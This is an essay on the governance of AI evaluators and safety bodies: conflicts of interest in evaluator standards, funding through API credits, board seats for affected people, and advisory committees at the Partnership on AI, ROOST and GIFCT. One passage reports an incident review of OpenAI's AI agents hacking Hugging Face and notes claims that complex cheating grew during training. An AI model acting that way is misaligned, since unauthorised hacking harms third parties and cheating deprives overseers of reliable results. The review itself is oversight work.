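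In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman finds other gaps in AEF-1. On the standard's checklist, evaluators state whether anyone working on an evaluation "simultaneously" works for the company or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, or hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. When METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026, one of the assessors was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks but still recorded "No". The scientific journal *PNAS* asks its authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months.

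Another gap is that AEF-1 forbids the tested company to control the evaluator but doesn't expressly forbid control by a rival. Anthropic invested in the start-up Goodfire in 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still has its shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would let it keep assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that nothing suggests Anthropic controls Goodfire. But if a bad grade for OpenAI helps Anthropic, a conflict-of-interest rule should cover both companies.

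The evaluators also wrote the standard for evaluators, AEF-1, which is awkward in the same way as Appia's members writing the criteria for assessing their own products. Bak-Coleman counts 39 references in AEF-1 and says roughly a third are to the authors' own work, while none engages with the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, calls AEF-1 a great start but only a "bronze standard". Regulators may eventually write a better one. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on how independent and how qualified outside evaluators of the riskiest general-purpose models should have to be.

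### AVERI's money and directors

AVERI has a stricter funding policy than SecureBio. It takes no cash from frontier AI companies or their executives, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, but it does take API credits, which let it use a company's models for free. The credits come from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab.

By January 2026, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted to cover 14 staff and two years of work (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Its donors include two philanthropic funders, Coefficient Giving and Halcyon Futures, and an insurer, the AI Underwriting Company. No donor provides most of the money.

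AVERI also accepts donations from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, provided they aren't executives. An engineer at such a company may own shares worth millions of dollars, so excluding executives doesn't exclude everyone with a financial interest. Brundage responds that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and would love to see more accountability. That is plausible, since people who wanted lenient audits would have little reason to support an institute that campaigns for strict ones. But outsiders would still have to trust the donors' motives, and the reason for keeping companies off the board is to avoid relying on that kind of trust.

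AVERI launched with a board of Miles Brundage, Max Henderson and Mike McCormick. Brundage is also the executive director, and used to lead the policy research and AGI readiness teams at OpenAI. IFP, a think tank where Brundage is a fellow, says in its profile *Miles Brundage* that Brundage also advises the research group Epoch AI and the RAND Corporation. McCormick founded Halcyon Futures, which funds AVERI, so a funder is represented on the board, though AVERI has no reason to audit that funder.

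Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 and, under a 48-month rule like that of *PNAS*, would have to declare the job until October 2028. Brundage and colleagues themselves recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. This matters less for AVERI than for METR, because AVERI itself conducts only a few pilot audits.

### Whether free credits create a dependence

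API credits can't pay salaries, so AVERI could survive without them. If a company withdrew its credits and a round of tests cost $40,000 at the normal price, an institute with AVERI's budget could pay for it, but a small university lab might have to drop the project.

In one respect, however, credits create more dependence than cash does. An organisation that loses one of six cash donors can make up the money from the other five. But credits from Anthropic can't be used to test Gemini, so having several donors protects an evaluator less than it would with cash. MINT Research reports that Brundage's most confident claim in defence of AVERI's policy is that having an explicit policy is better than drifting towards weak standards and money from the companies under audit.

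Permission to test matters more than the price, because a company can close an account or refuse to share an unreleased model, and no donor can make up for that. The ControlAI adviser says that insiders at evaluators have admitted they can't criticise AI companies in public without losing API access. These insiders are anonymous, so it's hard to know how common the fear is or whether any company has carried out such a threat. The Evaluator Forum's signatories ask for protection against retaliation, including funding that would continue after an unflattering report. A ban on board seats would not prevent this kind of retaliation, since a company can cut off access without one.

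### Access without a seat

Evidence from 2026 mostly contradicts the claim, made by supporters of contributor seats, that companies will open up only to organisations they help to run. SecureBio, which had a rule against control by developers at the time, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), frontier AI companies committed in September to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, testing and deployment.

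AVERI has shown that an outsider can test a company's model without seeing its inner workings or revealing the test questions to the company. MINT Research describes how AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in the summer of 2026. Google put the model into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. AVERI sent in encrypted questions from AILuminate's unused reserve. Both sides had to approve the code before it ran, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

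This was a limited success. Flash-Lite was a small, cheap model that had been on sale for about a year. AVERI gave its findings to Google in confidence, and nobody published a safety score. Google's own services helped verify that the enclave was secure, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent.

METR's work at OpenAI shows how a company can limit what an outsider examines. In August 2026 three investigators published a review of an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. But the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how to fix the behaviour and how it arose in training, which was perhaps the most important part of the story. They therefore could not check the claim, in an account OpenAI published the same day,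 that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model responsible.

It isn't clear that a seat on METR's board would have led OpenAI to agree to a wider scope. OpenAI might have trusted METR with more, or found it easier to keep the question off the agenda. Laws are a more reliable way to get access. From January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits and publish summaries. Companies will still choose their auditors, but they will no longer be free to refuse an audit.

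Customers can also give companies a reason to cooperate. Euro NCAP has published crash-test ratings for cars since 1997. Carmakers complained at first that the tests were too severe for any car to get the top rating, but a Volvo got it five months later. Manufacturers now cooperate because good ratings sell cars. AI evaluators are in a weaker position, though, because they can't buy an unreleased model the way anyone can buy a car and crash it.

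Companies have less reason to donate data than to accept an audit. A company that refuses an audit may lose customers, but few customers will ask whether it gave its chat logs to an incident register. The case for keeping companies with a stake off the board is therefore stronger for auditors and benchmarks, which companies have reasons to cooperate with anyway, than for shared databases, which rely more on goodwill.

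### Donors who own shares

If a stake in the result is a reason to keep AI companies off the board, it may also be a reason to keep off philanthropists who own shares in those companies. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. It funds AVERI, and it previously funded OpenAI and gave early funding to Apollo Research.

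Bak-Coleman argues that the field generally works this way, with billionaires investing in AI companies and funding charities, the charities setting up evaluators, and staff moving between all three. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some of these billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. The reply is partly convincing, because donors can't get richer from shares they have given away. But if the shares rise in value, the charity has more to give, and the evaluators it supports can hope for larger grants. Bak-Coleman instead answers that the donors' intentions don't matter, because the public will judge the structure.

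For consistency, rules on board seats should treat a funder with a large stake in an AI company like the company itself. If a foundation holds much of its wealth in Anthropic shares, its representative has a conflict of interest when the board decides whether to publish Anthropic's grade, whatever the foundation plans to do with the profits.

It would be much harder to refuse these donors' money as well. Evaluators that turned away AI companies and everyone who invested in them would lose some of their largest supporters, and governments have not offered to replace all of that funding. A complete ban would also exclude most university endowments and pension funds, since any fund that tracks the American stock market has large holdings in Nvidia, Microsoft and Google. An evaluator would need a threshold that separates a foundation with a few per cent of its assets in such a fund from one with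 half its assets in a single AI company. To apply it, the evaluator would have to know what its donors own, and Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 lets donors keep their stakes undisclosed.

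## The case for seats for the people affected

Some people think the main fault in most boards is that they lack people affected by AI. They would give seats to data subjects, users, workers and members of the public. An evaluator could exclude everyone with a stake in an AI company and still have this fault. Its board might consist of three professors, a retired judge and an accountant. None of them would gain from lenient grades, but perhaps none of them has ever confided in a chatbot or labelled violent images for a living.

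### A right to a say, and knowledge

One argument for these seats is that people have a right to a say in decisions that seriously affect them, much as citizens have a right to vote whether or not they vote wisely. The other is that affected people know things the rest of the board doesn't. For example, a patient may know that the hospital's records still list a drug they stopped taking years ago, and that the same mistake is common in the records of people with their condition.

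The two arguments call for different kinds of seat. Suppose a benchmark organisation wants to build a test from 10,000 patients' records. If it needs the patients' knowledge, it can look for one or two who have found mistakes in their own records, and it may learn as much by interviewing them as by giving them a vote. But if the patients have a right to a say, they should choose who speaks for them, and that person needs enough power to stop the plan.

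The hospital that supplies the records may not speak for the patients either. Both would suffer from a leak, so they agree about security. But if the benchmark organisation offers the hospital a cheap licence for the finished test, the hospital benefits while the patients bear the risk of being recognised. The hospital's lawyers will ask whether the law allows the deal, not whether the patients would agree to it. Giving the hospital a contributor seat could even hide the problem, because the other directors may feel they have already heard from the patients' side.

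### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line is an American nonprofit whose trained volunteers exchange text messages with people in distress, some of them suicidal. *Commentary on "Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships"* (2024), by former volunteer Tim Reierson, traces what the nonprofit promised about those messages. From February 2016, it told researchers on its website that it would never share data for commercial use: "Nope. Heck no. Not gonna happen." By 29 July 2017 it had removed the promise. Loris.ai, a for-profit company, was founded that November. In January 2018 it obtained a licence to use the conversations, with identifying details removed, and planned to build customer service software with them.

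Nancy Lublin, who founded the helpline Crisis Text Line, was chief executive of both it and Loris for at least a year and a half, according to a Politico investigation that Silicon Republic summarised. Loris had promised the helpline a share of its revenue. A Crisis Text Line blog post that Truth or Fiction quotes called the helpline the majority shareholder in Loris and added, "We literally own it." The helpline had the right to a seat on Loris's board, but it didn't nominate a replacement when Loris later asked Lublin to leave the board.

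Crisis Text Line therefore provided the data and held both a contributor seat and a majority stake, far more control than any platform has over a benchmark. This control protected the texters only as far as the helpline's directors chose to use it.

Before each conversation, the helpline sent texters a link to terms of service that mentioned possible future uses of their data. Texters could have their messages deleted by sending a codeword, which counsellors gave to those who asked. The data also included the volunteers' words, but Reierson says volunteers got their own terms only in October 2022, after the data sharing had ended.

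danah boyd, a researcher on technology and privacy, was a founding director of Crisis Text Line and voted for the creation of Loris. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022), boyd writes that nobody in crisis reads legal terms and that accepting them is not consent. Some directors supported Loris because its dividends or shares might one day pay for the helpline. boyd hoped that Loris would teach more people the skills of a crisis counsellor, so that fewer would need a helpline at all. The board refused to give Loris full access to its systems and offered it the same kind of controlled access that academic researchers had. "Knowing what I know now, I would not have," boyd writes of the vote.

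Politico published its story on 28 January 2022. Three days later the helpline ended the agreement and said it had been wrong to share the data. According to boyd, it had shared no data since its leadership changed in 2020. Removing names did not satisfy critics. The privacy group EPIC, which had supported the helpline's work on privacy for academic research, objected to any commercial use of the messages, however thoroughly they were anonymised.

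The helpline defended itself by citing a 2019 journal article in which leading academics had praised its data sharing. Reierson points out that seven of the article's authors sat on the helpline's data ethics committee and two on its clinical advisory board, and that the article disclosed none of this. The journal later issued a small correction. According to *Data sharing ethics at Crisis Text Line* (2025), the journal saw no attempt to deceive anyone, but its policy counts advisory board membership as an interest authors should declare. The ethics committee may not have known about Loris. One of its members, Megan Ranney, said the helpline had not told them.

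### Whether a texter would have changed the vote

A former texter on the board could have asked whether people would have kept texting if the helpline had told them it would use their conversations to help a subsidiary build a customer support tool. WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line’s Data Sharing* raised this question in 2022. Asking it takes no technical knowledge, and boyd's expertise in privacy was evidently no substitute for doing so. boyd describes the directors' debates about scrubbing the data and limiting access, but many critics cared less about these precautions than about the purpose of the deal.

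A single texter on the board might still have been outvoted. The board did hear from some affected people in June 2020, when employees raised serious concerns about the organisation, including its data practices, though these were not their main concern. boyd, who became chair that month, oversaw three audits of the helpline's data practices but deliberately left the contract with Loris for later, because the staff's other complaints seemed more urgent. The board froze the agreement but ended it only after another nineteen months and a press scandal. A director whose main concern was the texters might have kept the contract on the agenda.

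Texters would also disagree with each other. When more people write in than the counsellors can answer, the helpline uses software trained on old messages to put those in most danger first. It also uses old conversations to train counsellors. boyd thinks it would be unethical not to, even without explicit consent, because this helps the next person who writes in. One former texter might accept both uses but reject Loris, while another might want the helpline to delete everything. So a texter's seat would be easiest to defend for decisions about commercial use, where the people who bear the risk get the least in return.

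### Boards that mix companies and nonprofits

ROOST's free software helps platforms find and report child sexual abuse material and helps moderators review posts. ROOST launched with more than $27 million for its first four years. Its *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative* (2025) names the founding partners, who include Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and four philanthropic organisations.

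ROOST's president, Camille François, announced seven directors in December 2025 in *ROOST Welcomes Inaugural Board of Directors to Guide Mission and Long-Term Governance*. Three of them have ties to the founding partners or the safety industry. Vincent Courson works for Google. In *Launching ROOST*, François thanked Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, among the people at the Project Liberty Institute, a founding partner. Jamil Jaffer is a venture partner at Paladin Capital and invests in online safety companies. A stricter count would add Megan Smith, a former vice-president of Google, and Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, which supported the launch but was not a founding partner.

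ROOST's *Meet Our Team* lists a full board of ten directors: these seven, François, and two co-chairs, who are Discord's chief legal officer and an official of the Hewlett Foundation. Four of the ten have current ties to a founding partner or the safety industry. Judging by their jobs, none sits on the board as a survivor of abuse, a content moderator or a user whose posts a platform wrongly removed. Angela Lungati, who runs the nonprofit Ushahidi and works on giving communities more power over data, may come closest.

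François says that the safety communities who rely on the tools will govern them. However, according to ROOST's *Project Roles*, ROOST consults community members but gives them no explicit permissions, and its board appoints the committee that guides technical direction. Three of that committee's eight members work for Discord, OpenAI and Roblox. ROOST argues that its power is checked because anyone who dislikes its decisions can copy the code and develop a separate version. This protects a small platform with a few engineers, but not a teenager whose account the platform has closed by mistake.

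The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded in 2016 with more than 100 partner organisations, divides its board more formally. Its *Transparency and Governance* says that the bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and from nonprofits. An undated announcement that appears to be later, *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board*, guarantees only a "multistakeholder balance" between companies and public-benefit bodies, so it's unclear whether equal numbers are still required. The 18-member board listed in *Our Team* was still evenly split, with nine directors from companies such as Apple, Meta and OpenAI and nine from universities, foundations and other public or nonprofit bodies.

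In August 2025 the Partnership on AI replaced three of these directors. Google DeepMind and IBM each kept a seat. A director from a law school left, and Christina Colclough, an advocate for workers, joined. In 2026 the BBC's head of research and development replaced an Apple research director as chair.

This board is much broader than the Frontier Model Forum's, where member companies hold every seat. But a director from a nonprofit isn't necessarily an affected person, or someone affected people chose. The nine came from organisations such as the Ford Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University. They may care a great deal about someone an algorithm has refused a loan, but that person had no part in selecting them.

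The directors approve the Partnership's overall strategy but don't decide what its individual projects recommend. This rule stops companies from using their seats to weaken a report, and nonprofit directors from using theirs to strengthen one. Companies supplied 53% of the Partnership's revenue in 2025 and philanthropists the rest, according to its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). The Partnership treats its main corporate funding as general support, so that a company can't tie the money to a particular project.

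### A standards board, a workers' chamber and data collectives

Some proposals would give affected people a role in bodies with more influence over AI companies. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) call for a permanent body to write and keep revising the standards for AI audits, as similar bodies do in accounting. They want representatives of the people a model benefits and the people it harms to help decide what auditors examine. They say that people harmed by algorithms rarely help write standards at present.

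Manheim and colleagues' argument is mainly about knowledge. AI systems change so fast that a standard suited to the first version of ChatGPT would have been inadequate by the end of 2023. Nobody can list all the harms in advance, so a single consultation before the standard comes out isn't enough. An illustrator, for example, might ask auditors to check whether a company had left out of its training data the pictures that artists had asked it to exclude. The audit could establish the facts even before the courts had settled the law. Manheim and colleagues would also give AI companies an active role, since companies that resent an audit tend to comply grudgingly or try to deceive the auditor.

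Isabelle Ferreras, a sociologist at the University of Louvain, proposes in *Ethical and Safe AI Development* (2025) that each AI company should have two chambers, one for its shareholders and one for its workers. The two chambers would elect top management together, and either could veto a major strategic decision.

Germany already gives workers half the seats on the supervisory boards of some large companies, but the shareholders choose the chair, who breaks ties. If such a board split ten to ten over releasing a risky model, the shareholders' side would win. Under Ferreras's plan, the workers' chamber could block the release by a simple majority, whatever the shareholders wanted.

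Ferreras argues that workers should help govern companies because of both their rights and their knowledge. Ferreras compares a company governed only by shareholders to a Britain with a House of Lords and no House of Commons. Workers also learn about dangers long before regulators do, and companies make decisions about AI continually, so outside rules will always lag behind. Whistleblower protections help only after something has gone wrong, and companies can offset them with generous severance packages that require silence.

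The proposal would do more for employees than for anyone else. An engineer with valuable shares in an AI company has some of the same reasons to want an early launch as an outside investor. The people who label its data often work for contractors, so they might not get a vote in the workers' chamber, and users certainly wouldn't. Ordinary companies offer some evidence of how worker directors behave in practice.

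In a data collective, people pool their records in an organisation that they control, usually by electing its board, and the organisation decides who may use the records and for what. Suppose 3,000 people with diabetes form one. They could let a university use their records for free, charge a chatbot company and refuse an insurer. If the chatbot company later wanted to use the records for something else, it would have to ask again. A data collective resembles the farmers' cooperatives in Hansmann's theory, and gives its members more power than one seat on another organisation's board would.

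It suits people who know they are contributing and don't mind others knowing. People who text a crisis line might mind, because a ballot sent by text could reveal to a parent or partner that they had asked for help. People who appear in abuse images can hardly band together to license those images.

### Who chooses the representative

If the existing directors choose who fills an affected person's seat, they may pick somebody agreeable, and the seat will do little except improve the organisation's image. Supporters reply that patients' groups or unions could choose instead, or that an organisation could draw names by lot from users who volunteer. But a patients' group may take money from drug companies, and volunteers tend to have more free time and stronger opinions than other users. Still, nobody elected the professors and foundation officers who sit on these boards now, so the alternatives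 only have to improve on the current arrangement.

The law creates a harder problem because a director may offer a group's point of view but must not vote as its delegate, as Aprill and Horwitz explained with their example of a student trustee. So a former texter on a helpline's board would have to vote for what they believed served the helpline's purposes, even if most texters disagreed.

This matters little if the purpose of the seat is to give the board the texter's knowledge. But if texters have a right to decide, an ordinary seat doesn't give them that power. The helpline's founding documents might do better, for instance by forbidding commercial use of the conversations unless a panel of former texters agrees. The panel wouldn't need a seat on the board, and the directors couldn't outvote it.

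### Access Now's resignation

A seat may also be a token that gives an organisation a reputation for listening without changing what it does. Access Now, a digital rights group, made this kind of complaint when it resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020, after about a year as a member. It wrote that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" there, and that it had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance, and had concluded that the Partnership would never support one.

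The Partnership's executive director, Terah Lyons, replied in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) that changing an industry takes time and that the Partnership had run programmes for only two years. Lyons said companies had begun to make incremental changes, and cited Facebook's and Microsoft's part in a contest to detect deepfakes. Lyons also mentioned work on fairness and transparency but declined to name the companies involved, which makes that claim hard to check. The Partnership had published educational material on facial recognition but taken no position, because it decided case by case where it could have the most effect.

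More than half of the Partnership's members were nonprofit, civic or human rights groups, and its board began with six company directors and six from nonprofits, so a lack of nonprofits doesn't fully explain Access Now's frustration. Access Now was a member but had no board seat, so its departure doesn't show what a director could have achieved. Part of the dispute was also a disagreement about policy, and an organisation can listen carefully to someone who wants a ban and still decide against it.

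But the case reveals a weakness in equal representation. Amazon and Microsoft, both members, sold facial recognition, while other members such as the American Civil Liberties Union campaigned against it. When an organisation seeks consensus, a disagreement like this usually leaves it without a position, which the companies can accept because they remain free to keep selling. Amazon and Microsoft did suspend sales to the American police in June 2020, during the largest protests in the country's history, but the Partnership had not called for a ban.

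Affected people therefore gain more from equal votes when they want to stop something than when they want to start it. If texters had held half the votes at Crisis Text Line, they could have blocked the deal with Loris. At the Partnership, affected people with half the votes would still have needed support from some of the companies to get a ban on facial recognition, or even a recommendation for one.

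### Time, expertise and delay

Directors from companies usually attend meetings as part of their jobs, and can ask a colleague to explain a technical paper. A care worker may have to give up a day's pay to attend, and read the same paper without help in their own time. An organisation can pay directors from affected groups, train them and give them an adviser who doesn't report to its chief executive. It can also seat at least two of them, so that neither has to speak for everyone or be the only person asking what a term means. They don't need to be experts on model training, since boards don't expect that of their lawyers either.

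Critics also say that wider boards decide more slowly, and Hansmann's warning about owners with different interests supports them. Delay could be dangerous if a database of terrorist videos couldn't add footage of an ongoing attack until its board met. Staff can handle such emergencies under rules the board has approved in advance, and leave the board the decisions that can wait. The Loris deal was one of those decisions, as Crisis Text Line's promise disappeared from its website more than five months before the licence was granted. That was enough time to ask some former texters what they thought.

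## The case for a voice without a vote

A board can listen to far more people than it can sensibly give votes to. The fourth view is that one group should govern, and everyone else with a stake should advise it or attend its meetings as an observer.

This compromise takes two forms. In one, an independent board governs and companies advise it. The nine directors of a benchmark might have no ties to the industry, but send their board papers every quarter to a committee of engineers from the companies they test. The aim is to keep the board credible while still drawing on what the engineers know. In the other form, companies govern and outsiders advise them. This keeps the companies willing to pay for a shared tool and supply it with data, while people outside the industry warn them of harms they might overlook.

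Having a standing committee read the board's papers mostly answers the objection from supporters of contributor seats that staff only consult a guest when they already suspect a problem. Advisers can also be open about whose interests they represent. A director from a chatbot company is supposed to set the employer's wishes aside, but an adviser from the same company can say that the company wants a later publication date, and the board can discount the advice accordingly.

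### Industry advisers for a UN panel

In April 2025, while governments were negotiating the design of a UN scientific panel on AI, three researchers linked to Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published a detailed plan of the first kind, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025). They proposed that a committee of 15 to 20 experts write the panel's annual report. Nobody could join while working for a company or a government, or while earning significant consultancy fees from one. Former employees could join, so an engineer might leave an AI company one month and start on the committee the next.

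Companies would get one advisory council, with members from large developers, smaller firms and businesses that use AI, and civil society would get another. Each council would meet the experts at least three times a year and comment on a working draft. Morse and colleagues write that people in industry have "unparalleled information on AI capabilities and risks" and may share more of it if the meetings are regular.

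Each council could also add footnotes to the report, but only if all its members agreed. This rule would stop a company from using a footnote to dispute a finding about its own product, but it could also keep out a valid objection from a single member. For example, a start-up on the council might know that a safety test the draft described as cheap would cost more than its annual budget. A large developer that wanted the test to become compulsory could block a footnote saying so.

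The plan would still let some people with industry ties help write the findings. Four working groups would do much of the research, and each could include up to three experts with ties to industry or civil society. The groups would decide by consensus, so one of these experts could hold up a finding, which a single director usually can't do on a board that votes by majority.

Governments would have the most power. A council of 40 states would approve the experts and the final report, and could rewrite a passage if two-thirds of them, or 27 states, agreed. Governments build and buy AI, so they have a stake too. Morse and colleagues defend giving them this power on the grounds that a report has more effect on policy when governments support it. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly settled on a simpler design, a single panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity.

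### Microsoft as an observer at OpenAI

OpenAI gave Microsoft a non-voting seat on its board in November 2023, after the previous board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and then agreed to his return. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI. It gave up the seat in July 2024, saying that the new board had made good progress and an observer was no longer needed.

By then competition regulators in Brussels, London and Washington were examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. They cared about a non-voting seat because a large investor can influence a company's strategy without voting on it. An observer may also hear about a product months before its launch, and Microsoft sold AI products that competed with OpenAI's. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but did not control it, and closed its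 inquiry.

A benchmark would face a similar problem, because an observer from a chatbot company who heard the board discuss next year's test questions would gain a great deal without casting a vote. The board would have to send the observer out for that item, just as it would a director with a conflict of interest. If it had to do so at most meetings, it might do better to ask the company for written advice instead.

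### GIFCT's board and database

The longest-running example of outsiders advising a company board is the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). Facebook, Microsoft, YouTube and Twitter announced it in June 2017, about six months after the launch of a shared database of hashes. By November 2026 it had 44 member companies (GIFCT, 2026). Anthropic joined in 2025 (GIFCT, *Our Impact in 2025*, 2026).

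When a member platform finds a terrorist video, it can compute the file's hash and add that to the database. Other members compare the hashes of files on their own services with those in the database. A member that finds a match decides under its own rules whether to remove the post. The database holds only hashes, so outsiders can't inspect it to see which videos have been added.

Civil society groups set out the dangers of this in two letters published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT 2020). Each company applies its own definition of terrorism when it adds a hash, and small platforms may remove every match automatically because they can't afford to review them. Suppose an activist in Syria posts footage of a bombing as evidence of a war crime, and one platform mistakes it for propaganda. The footage could then disappear from several other sites, and the activist might never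 learn why.

Companies hold all the votes on GIFCT's operating board. Meta chairs it in 2026, Microsoft and YouTube sit on it as founders, and the member companies elected Discord and Twitch for the year. According to GIFCT's governance page in spring 2024, the board also provides the operating budget. An Independent Advisory Committee of civil society members, academics, governments and intergovernmental bodies advises the board. The committee's chair is a non-voting member of the board under GIFCT's *Terms of Reference* for the committee.

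### The groups that refused to join

Eighteen human rights and civil liberties groups, including Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, declined to apply when GIFCT sought members for the committee in early 2020. In February they told the founding companies that civil society's presence would be "window-dressing" unless GIFCT changed course significantly.

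One of the groups' main objections was that governments would sit on the committee. Officials could press companies to remove lawful posts under the platforms' own rules, without a court order. Some groups also receive government money or face government surveillance, and might not speak freely in front of officials. The groups asked for an independent public assessment of GIFCT's risks to human rights, an outside audit of the content behind the hashes, and more public information about the database.

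In July, sixteen groups, most of which had written before, said GIFCT still hadn't addressed their concerns. They wrote that without their participation, the committee consisted almost entirely of government officials and academics. Some planned to join GIFCT's working groups anyway, because they had useful expertise and thought GIFCT's growing role could threaten human rights.

Staying away may have achieved something, since GIFCT later published a human rights assessment, but the groups got less of what they wanted on the database. GIFCT (2025) describes the database's composition in an annual report, but the activist can't learn from a breakdown by category whether a particular video is in it. A working group also reviewed the criteria for adding content, with help from START, a consortium that studies terrorism. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* promised changes during 2025. Better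 criteria should prevent some mistakes, but only an audit of the content would find those already there. By refusing to join, the groups also left the committee without some of the people most likely to keep asking for that audit.

### What became of 31 recommendations

In its *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report* (2023), the GIFCT Independent Advisory Committee complained that the board had not consulted it on the choice of a new executive director, despite repeated requests. It wanted advance notice of decisions about which companies to admit, and often couldn't tell which of its suggestions the board had accepted. Its chair attended board meetings as an observer, but limits on what the chair could tell the other members about the board's decisions made the role less useful to them. The committee wanted those limits loosened.

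The board shared the blame with the committee, which acknowledged that it had sometimes delivered advice late and that some of its civil society members had contributed little. The committee attributed this partly to limited capacity and partly to the board's slow replies. It also found that GIFCT had carried out several of its earlier recommendations on working groups.

The GIFCT Independent Advisory Committee made 31 recommendations for 2024. Its *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report 2024 and Forward Plan for 2025* (2025) praised progress on "many" of them but gave no count. GIFCT had admitted seven more companies, bringing its total to 32, but many members were subsidiaries, so the growth had added little variety in region, language or size. GIFCT had also reviewed its funding, focused its working groups on practical tools and begun to use its emergency procedure for attacks outside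 the United States.

The committee had also wanted a larger board, with a smaller platform on it by mid-2024. The board changed its bylaws to allow five to seven companies, but then shrank from four to three when X, formerly Twitter, left. Khaleej Times, citing *The Sunday Times*, reported that some GIFCT members thought X's seat damaged the organisation's credibility because of posts by Hamas on the platform. In 2023 the committee had asked GIFCT to hold companies on the board to the same standards as other members, but it had no power to remove them. The committee wrote only that X had stepped out, and did not suggest that its advice was the reason.

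Discord and Twitch won their seats in December 2025. GIFCT (2025) linked the larger board to the committee's advice and to the human rights assessment, both of which had recommended it. So advisers without a vote helped to change who governs GIFCT. But the change came almost eighteen months after the committee's deadline, and neither company is small (Amazon owns Twitch). The advice was also fairly easy for the companies to take, since it gave votes to more companies and none to outsiders. The committee's rules still give it no part in choosing the executive director.

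For 2025 the committee replaced its long list with three priorities: making GIFCT more valuable to its members, improving the members' tools, and briefing them on new threats. A shorter list was probably sensible, but these priorities are closer to consulting than oversight, and none concerns lawful posts that platforms remove by mistake. Advisers who want a board to listen have a reason to focus on advice it will welcome.

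### The missing civil society majority

GIFCT's governance page describes a committee with a majority from civil society and a minority from governments and intergovernmental bodies. The *Terms of Reference* are stricter, requiring 60% of members to come from outside government and forbidding governments to hold a majority of seats. The table compares these rules with GIFCT's lists of members and the committee's own count in March 2025. Academics count as civil society.

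| Date | Civil society | Governments | Intergovernmental bodies | Civil society share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | 10 | 7 | 2 | 53% |
| March 2025 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 50% |
| 2026, longer list | 10 | 6 | 2 | 56% |
| 2026, shorter list | 3 | 6 | 2 | 27% |

None of these committees reached 60%. Governments hold six of the eleven seats on the shorter list, so that committee breaks all three rules. Neither 2026 list has a date, but the longer one is probably older, since it is closer to the committee of 20 that GIFCT had in October 2025. If so, seven civil society members left during 2026 and GIFCT did not replace them.

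Neither list names a chair. GIFCT (2025) thanked the previous chair, Ghayda Hassan, in June 2025 as Hassan's term ended. Four months later, GIFCT (2025) announced that Jonathan Russell, who had once worked on terrorism prevention at Meta, had taken over. The rules bar representatives of member companies from serving as chair, but not their former employees. If the post is now empty, outsiders don't even have their non-voting seat on the board.

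GIFCT was losing interest in the committee, or at least in its existing form. GIFCT's *2025 Annual Member Forum* (2025) lists the committee among the participants and its chair among the opening speakers. The equivalent passages about the 2026 forum mention only member companies and the board's leaders. *Bridging Sectors* (Fink and Lebsack, 2026), an article on working with outsiders that GIFCT's executive director and communications lead wrote in August 2026, names many partner organisations but not the committee. In November GIFCT announced a new Independent Advisory Council, as part of a move to a "more flexible, integrated, and expertise-driven model". A flexible model might attract better advisers, but it could also make it easier for the board to choose whom it hears from.

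### When a board has to listen

Companies that advise an independent board can often make it listen, because they can withhold data or refuse to let it test their models. Human rights groups that advise a company board have much less to withhold, so they depend more on the rules. Giving advisers a voice without a vote is therefore safer for a benchmark with company advisers than for a company-run database with outside advisers.

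The simplest protection is to publish the advice together with the board's answer. Directors will probably think harder about a refusal if they have to defend it in public rather than in a private letter to the committee. Hassan wrote in the report for 2024 that GIFCT's board may ignore the committee if it explains why. That is an improvement on GIFCT's *Interim Terms of Reference* (2021), which didn't require the board to answer. But the governance page links to two of the committee's annual reports and only one response from the board.

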